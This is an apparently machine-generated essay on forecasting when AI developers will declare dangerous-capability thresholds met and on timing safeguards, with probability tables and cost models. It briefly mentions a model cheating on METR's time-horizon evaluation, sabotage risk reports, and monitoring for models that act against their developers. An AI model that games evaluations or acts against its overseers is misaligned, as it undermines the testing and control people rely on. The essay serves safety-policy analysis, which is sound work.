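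The share sale may have affected the timing, because it gave the company two motives to declare early that were unrelated to test results. Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so the company has a strong reason to disclose a threshold as soon as staff think it has been met. The warning could also help to sell the shares. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the first amendment, notes that sceptics may see talk of self-improving models as promotion.

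### How the companies' warnings turned out

| Warning | Declaration | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025: "on the cusp" of High in biology | July 2025, as a precaution | Under 5 months |
| Anthropic, February 2025: next model may well need ASL-3 protections | May 2025, as a precaution | 3 months |
| Anthropic, November 2025: next weapons threshold may soon be impossible to rule out | None a year later | None |
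| OpenAI, December 2025: planning as though each new model could be High in cyber | February 2026, as a precaution | 2 months |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026: cannot rule out Critical in cyber | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026: "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold | 10 November 2026, on expected progress | 8 days |

Five of the six warnings were followed by a declaration within five months. This is a good record, but the companies were predicting their own decisions and could test models that outsiders didn't know about. The sample also favours them, because people remember a warning better when a declaration follows it.

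None of the six included a probability or a deadline, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. "Near future" could have meant April 2025 or sometime in 2026. If OpenAI had given a 60 per cent chance of High by the end of July 2025, people could have compared its accuracy with an outsider's.

The last two warnings were also much less useful than the others. In both cases the company already had the evidence and was close to a decision, so it was describing its position more than making a prediction. Outsiders should take such statements very seriously, but they can't count on getting them more than a few weeks before the decision.

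### When the wording changes first

Anthropic's AI research threshold has changed along with the rest of its policy. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the March 2025 version, which covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or one that caused progress to accelerate too quickly. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic defined this doubling of the pace more clearly and said the change did not significantly alter the substance.

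Suppose someone in mid-2025 gave a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2026, Anthropic would declare that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic has since declared an AI research threshold met, but on the basis of a doubling of progress, and its policy no longer requires it to decide whether a model can do that job. A strict resolver would say no and a generous one might say yes, but either way the forecaster has learned very little about whether she was right.

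She could have allowed for this in advance. If there was a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic would rewrite the policy before the deadline, and half of such rewrites would remove the category, there was a 25 per cent chance that the category would disappear. If the question resolves no in that case, her 60 per cent forecast should have been 0.75 × 0.60, or 45 per cent. The 50 per cent now looks low, because Anthropic changed its policy in February, April, May and July 2026. According to UA.News, it was also considering another revision in November, to keep the development of frontier models under human control.

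Companies might also rewrite a threshold because they are about to cross it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects this when the crossing seems harmless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also predicts that a developer will treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. If he is right, a forecaster should spend less time on the exact wording and more on finding out whether the company's staff are worried.

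The events of November fit only part of this view. Anthropic was considering a revision and could have changed the threshold before meeting it, but it declared the existing one met. This isn't a strong test of his prediction, since the company clearly did not think the acceleration was harmless. OpenAI's removal of its persuasion category isn't a strong test either, because the company had not announced that any model was about to reach High.

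### Forecasts from outside the companies

Very few outsiders have forecast when a developer will declare a threshold crossed. The largest group responded to the AI 2025 survey, and their median probability for a High rating in CBRN was 30 per cent. Most of the others traded in prediction markets, some of which had badly defined questions, or wrote on their own sites. No large panel of experts or superforecasters seems to have published dates for the current thresholds.

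Ajeya Cotra came closest to predicting the November determination. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compared METR's public findings with the text of Anthropic's policy and concluded on 6 November that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced its determination four days later. Cotra works at METR, but she had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted report, so anyone could have used her method. However, this was a single judgement, made after the company had said it might cross the threshold "imminently".

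Earlier outside forecasts of the acceleration were much too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. If those figures measure the same thing as METR's 1.9, the increase was 0.9, at least three times the 0.15 to 0.3 that Greenblatt expected. Someone who relied on his forecast would have predicted that the determination would come well after 2026, even if they understood perfectly how Anthropic makes decisions.

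The most detailed current forecast, from FutureSearch's automated system, gives a 78 per cent chance that, by 21 May 2027, Anthropic will either formally declare that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds or activate equivalent safeguards. The forecast assigns a higher probability to the safeguards than to a declaration. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development by 1 January 2027 and a framework on the pace of progress by 15 January. Its next risk report is due around February.

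These dates make it likely that Anthropic will add safeguards before the deadline, but it may not describe them in a way that counts. The company could report meeting a roadmap goal without saying that it had "activated" anything. If a forecaster gives a 95 per cent chance that Anthropic adds substantial safeguards in time and an 80 per cent chance that the resolver accepts them as equivalent, the safeguards route alone gives 76 per cent, close to FutureSearch's total. Most of the uncertainty would then be about whether the resolver accepts the safeguards.

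A developer seems less likely to declare that a particular model has crossed a threshold. FutureSearch points out that Anthropic increasingly assesses AI research at the level of the whole company, so it may never make a separate determination for a more capable model. On weapons, the late-2026 median in *AI and Biological Risk* was for the ability itself, and a model could have that ability for some time before any developer declared that it had crossed CB-2 or an equivalent threshold.

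### What a precautionary declaration tells the public

Critics argue that a declaration means little when a company makes it for lack of proof that a model is safe. Such a company will declare thresholds crossed for many harmless models, and outsiders can't check the evidence. Critics were already doubtful in June 2026, when Anthropic warned that AI might soon start to improve itself. Tom's Hardware reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the warning a "bait and switch" because Anthropic had shown only that people could write code faster with AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the warning was a genuine call to slow down.

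The November determination is open to the same objection. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR was able to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

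The critics are right that a precautionary declaration is weak evidence of danger. Suppose one new model in five is really above a threshold. A cautious developer declares the threshold crossed for 95 per cent of the models above it, but also for 60 per cent of those below. After a declaration, the chance that the model is above the threshold rises only from 20 to 28 per cent:

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60) = 0.28.

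But when the same cautious developer decides not to declare, the chance that the model is above the threshold falls from 20 to 3 per cent. A developer that waits for strong evidence might declare for 60 per cent of the models above the threshold and 5 per cent of those below. Its declarations would raise the chance to 75 per cent, but its decisions not to declare would lower it only to about 10 per cent. The cautious rule therefore makes declarations less informative and decisions not to declare more informative, which is reasonable if missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake.

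This reply works only if the developer really needs good evidence to clear a model, and outside reviewers have sometimes doubted that. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. If a developer clears models on weak arguments, the public can infer much less from its silence than the 3 per cent suggests.

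A declaration can also matter because of what the company does next, regardless of what it implies about danger. Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the AI research threshold calls for recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, and systematically testing whether models are pursuing the goals they should. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised later in November to extend the company's six-week delay to new models if he was not satisfied with progress by January, and moved dozens of staff to safety work. He said the decision was not a response to any incident. It is unclear whether the determination contributed to the decision, so the delay is only suggestive evidence that declaring a threshold crossed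 changes what a developer does.

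## Deciding when to prepare, given an uncertain forecast

Developers' own warnings have come between eight days and five months before they declared a threshold crossed. Safeguards can take longer than that to build, so work on them has to begin while the date of the crossing is still uncertain. A developer that can't predict the date can still plan for an early one, test often, act while its models are some way below the threshold, or protect every new model as if it had crossed the threshold.

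### Counting back from an early date

Suppose safeguards take six months to build, and the median forecast is that a model will cross the threshold in 12 months. A developer that plans for the median date will start work six months from now and have a 50 per cent chance of finishing too late. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, it has to finish by the date at which the forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that a model has already crossed the threshold.

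The 10 per cent point depends on how uncertain the forecast is. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If the median is *m* months, the 10 per cent point is *m* × e^(−1.28*σ*) months.

| Spread | Range with about two-thirds of the probability | 10 per cent point | Latest date to start | Chance of being late if work starts today |
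|---|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* = 0.3 | 9 to 16 months | 8.2 months | In about two months | 1% |
| *σ* = 0.7 | 6 to 24 months | 4.9 months | About a month ago | 16% |

Both developers have the same median, but the one with the less certain forecast should already have begun preparing. In this case, uncertainty about the date is a reason to start sooner rather than wait for a better forecast.

Real forecasts have had both spreads. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues projected when models would reach 90 per cent on Cybench, with an interval corresponding to a *σ* of roughly 0.3. Their interval for human-expert level on RE-Bench corresponded to a *σ* of roughly 0.7, which puts the 10 per cent point around November 2025. Models reached expert level about a year before the central date, so someone who planned to be ready by the 10 per cent point would have been ready at about the right time.

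A narrow spread helps only if the median is right. Suppose the developer with a *σ* of 0.3 thinks the true median is equally likely to be 12 months or six. The 10 per cent point then falls from 8.2 months to just under five, and this developer should also have started a month ago. Past forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too late than too early, so a planner should take the possibility of an earlier median seriously.

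The six months needed to build safeguards is also a forecast. If the building time has a lognormal spread of 0.3 around six months, the developer with the narrower forecast has a 5 per cent chance of being late even if it starts today, up from 1 per cent when the building time is fixed.

### Testing intervals and safety margins

Regular testing lets a developer correct its forecast before the safeguards are due. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, which gave its teams more time for elicitation. It also disclosed that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

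A fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra training compute, also triggered a full round of tests. Anthropic kept both triggers in its policy of May 2025 and aimed to finish each round, including the decision, within about a month.

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also analyses a model in internal use within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI times its safety reviews by a model's stage of development rather than by date.

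A developer's models improve between tests, however often it tests. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in six months. If the threshold were an eight-hour task and the developer tested every six months, one model could manage 3.3-hour tasks at one test and a newer model could manage eight-hour tasks at the next. The developer therefore needs a safety margin, so that it acts at a capability level below the threshold.

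A margin of 2.4 times only ensures that a test takes place before the crossing. The developer also needs time to run the test and to build the safeguards if it has not started on them.

| What the margin has to cover | Months | Growth in task length | Level at which to act, for an eight-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests | 6 | 2.4 times | 3.3 hours |
| The same, and one month of testing | 7 | 2.8 times | 2.8 hours |
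| The same, and six months to build safeguards | 13 | 6.8 times | 1.2 hours |
| The same, with tests every three months | 10 | 4.4 times | 1.8 hours |

Testing twice as often saves only three of the 13 months, because building the safeguards still takes six months. Building them in advance saves those six months.

The margin also depends on the growth rate. A developer that used AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months would expect growth of only 3.1 times in 13 months, and would act when a model reached 2.6 hours. If task lengths in fact doubled every 4.7 months, models would go from 2.6 to eight hours in 7.6 months. In the worst case, a model passes 2.6 hours just after a test, and the developer learns this seven months later. It would then have less than three weeks to build safeguards that take six months.

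Anthropic's original policy included a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer measured in effective compute. When the company dropped the buffer, it acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. Under the later policy, the company still asked staff for informal forecasts of how models would do on the same tests at the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the company could also keep it within the margin by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were in place.

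### Alert thresholds and precautionary protection

Google DeepMind still has an explicit margin. Its alert threshold prompts a closer examination and a response plan before a model reaches a critical level. In the example above, the alert would have to come at 1.2 hours if staff began building safeguards only after the alert, but could come as late as 2.8 hours if the safeguards were ready to switch on.

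Anthropic once had a similar checkpoint for automated AI research. Under its May 2025 policy, the company tested whether models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and it aimed to have met or nearly met its ASL-3 security standard by the time they could. The current policy has no such checkpoint for AI research, although Anthropic writes in it that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for lighter measures may be sensible.

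A developer can also stop trying to predict when a model will cross a capability threshold and treat each new model as if it already had. OpenAI has planned as if each new model had High cyber capability since December 2025, and Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for as long as its models can help novices make weapons. Anthropic also took this approach to reporting in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, but found that ability increasingly hard to rule out. It therefore published the kind of sabotage risk report that its policy required only for models above that threshold.

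METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a version of this rule that requires no new judgement about danger. Three companies had already applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Under the template, a developer presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has reached the same level, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. The Active Site trial would be a weak reason to remove the safeguards, because it was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success.

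A developer that treats every model as if it had crossed one capability level no longer has to decide when to prepare for that level, but it still has to decide when to prepare for the next. OpenAI went from precautionary High to Critical in cybersecurity in less than seven months. Once a developer has dealt with the lower level, it needs to start forecasting the higher one immediately.

### The date the EU asks for

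The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk for dangers such as cyber attacks and CBRN weapons. For each danger with tiers, they must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

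A signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other companies, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It estimates when it will have the model, which can be months before release. This is the right date for planning security, because thieves can steal an unreleased model.

For planning safeguards, the most useful part of such an estimate would be an early percentile, which a company could compare with the time the safeguards will take. From a range of "2027 to 2030" without probabilities, a company can't tell whether it should begin today or can wait a year. Estimates also go out of date quickly. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Signatories reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they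 have reason to think them inadequate.

An example from METR's template shows how hard the estimate is. Its example tier for cyber attacks is a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a typical expert eight hours. AISI's estimate for the best models in mid-2025 was a little over an hour. Eight hours is three doublings from one hour, so a developer assuming an eight-month doubling time would have expected to reach the tier in mid-2027, and one assuming 4.7 months would have expected to reach it in about September 2026. Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's tasks of that length in April 2026, about five months earlier than even the faster projection.

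The public may never see the estimates. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks but publish only summarised versions "as necessary", according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*. A developer may therefore have made estimates even if its public framework contains no dates. Anthropic's policy gives no dates for when its models might reach its thresholds, but the company says it will use separate documents where regulators require more than the policy covers.

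### Whether easier abilities give warning

Safety margins and alert thresholds both assume that models will show some easier ability, a precursor, before they become dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks this reasoning into separate assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that regulators should make developers publish and defend each assumption, and should stop development if the defence is inadequate. Their second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), concludes that current methods cannot reliably forecast what future models will be able to do. Two years of results now bear on the assumptions in the first paper.

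The precursor has to be necessary, because if a model can become dangerous without it, its absence doesn't show that the model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart accept that models will probably learn some skills before others, such as basic programming before writing complicated code with a hidden back door, but they think nobody can prove such an order in advance.

Later events have supported caution about relying on precursor capabilities for warning. Many respondents to the AI 2025 survey who doubted that OpenAI would rate a model High for CBRN had in effect used skill at inventing new threats as the precursor. That skill gave no warning, because models came close enough to High by helping novices with known threats. Mythos Preview's first failure on AISI's Cooling Tower test could have similarly misled people, because the model got stuck before it reached the industrial equipment.

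The precursor also has to appear before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a third factor, such as a better training method, could produce both together. This is plausible, given the finding that one general factor explains about 80 per cent of the differences between models' benchmark scores. But a general factor also gives some reason to expect that models will pass easy tests before hard ones of the same kind, and so far they mostly have. They outperformed the typical virologist before they matched the best team, and they completed short cyber tasks before long ones. The assumption that the precursor comes first has held up better than the others, at least where the precursor is an easier version of the same task.

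Testers then have to measure the precursor well. The second paper gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, which tests how well models find and exploit security flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of one common type of flaw. With better tools, it exploited 71 per cent on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

This problem persists. The larger token budget AISI tried made a difference equivalent to about 13 months of progress, which would eliminate even the largest margin in the table above. Testers can reduce this error by spending more, but they have less control over cheating, which left METR without a usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

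Finally, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability has to be longer than the testing interval. Nobody has a method for predicting how long the gap will be, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, but some gaps are now known.

| Earlier sign | Later result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A model beats the median virologist, February 2024 | A model matches the best team, April 2025 | 14 months |
| OpenAI treats a model as High in cyber, February 2026 | OpenAI names its first Critical model, September 2026 | Just under 7 months |
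| A model first finishes AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, April 2026 | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra, which later solves the harder Zero Energy, September 2026 | 5 months |

Only the first gap was long enough to cover a six-month testing interval, a month of testing and six months of building. The third was shorter than the testing interval alone, although a set-up error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. These three pairs are also a favourable sample, because a precursor is easy to pick out once the later result is known, whereas someone in 2024 would have had to guess which tests to watch.

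The evidence supports starting to prepare when a precursor appears, but it gives much less support to the idea that a developer can safely wait until then. Waiting safely depends on two assumptions, that the dangerous capability cannot emerge without the precursor and that the precursor is measured well, and these have proved the least reliable.

### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

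The 10 per cent point in the first example was a choice, and it implies a view about costs. Suppose each month of having safeguards ready too early costs *a*, and each month of having them too late costs *b*. Postponing the readiness date by a day saves a day of *a* if no model has crossed by then, and adds a day of *b* if one has. The two balance on the date when the probability that a model has already crossed equals

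*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, the developer should plan for the median. If it is nine times as bad, the developer should plan for the 10 per cent point. If it is 99 times as bad, the developer should plan for the 1 per cent point, which is 2.4 months away with the wide spread and 6.0 months away with the narrow one. In that last case, the developer has to start today even with the narrow spread.

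*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti, has the most detailed estimate of *b*. It considers a future in which AI helps many more graduates make a virus and plan attacks, with no further safeguards. Righetti estimates that epidemics started by lone attackers would then cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. That is 1,000 expected deaths for each month of delay. The reviewers' median estimates imply about half as many. Both figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for total deaths in that future is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

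Preparing early costs less, but figures for it are harder to find. In May 2025, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. At a hypothetical company of 2,000 people, that would be 100 to 200 staff, or $5 million to $10 million a month at a monthly cost of $50,000 each. If the company's unprotected model accounted for 1 per cent of Righetti's $100 billion, each month of delay would cost about $83 million, and the company should plan for a date between the 6th and 11th percentiles of its forecast. If the model accounted for only 0.1 per cent, the right date would be close to the median. The choice of date therefore depends heavily on how much harm one developer's delay would add, which is least clear when rivals have similar models.

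The company also pays for early preparation itself, while the public bears most of the harm from an epidemic. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore choose a later date than a regulator would. Anthropic argues that if careful developers alone take the most expensive precaution, a pause in development, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a reason not to pause alone, but it hardly justifies delaying safeguards that let a company continue development.

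When to prepare also depends on the kind of danger. If a model unexpectedly turns out to be able to help with weapons, its developer can still keep it from the public until the safeguards are ready. As long as nobody steals the model, preparing late mainly delays the release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers may not have this option with a model that could itself act against them, because the danger begins with training and internal use. Developers therefore need to prepare for that danger by the earlier date.

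Anthropic was recently late in preparing for its AI research threshold. Its policy lists comprehensive monitoring for that threshold, but the company's target date for having it in place is more than seven weeks after it declared the threshold met. This is not a breach, because the policy sets no deadline, and partial monitoring may already exist.

The main downside of preparing early is that safeguards block legitimate users once developers switch them on. Building safeguards but leaving them off takes mainly staff time, though some of that work may be wasted if the threat differs from what developers expected. Anthropic stopped specifying exact protections for future models because it found fixed lists too rigid.

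Temporary measures can shorten the wait further. The May 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to block some answers, send risky requests to a weaker model, or store the model on an isolated network while it finished the full protections. If such measures took one month instead of six, the developer with the wide spread would be ready nearly four months early instead of a month late. Its users would get a worse product until the permanent safeguards were ready.
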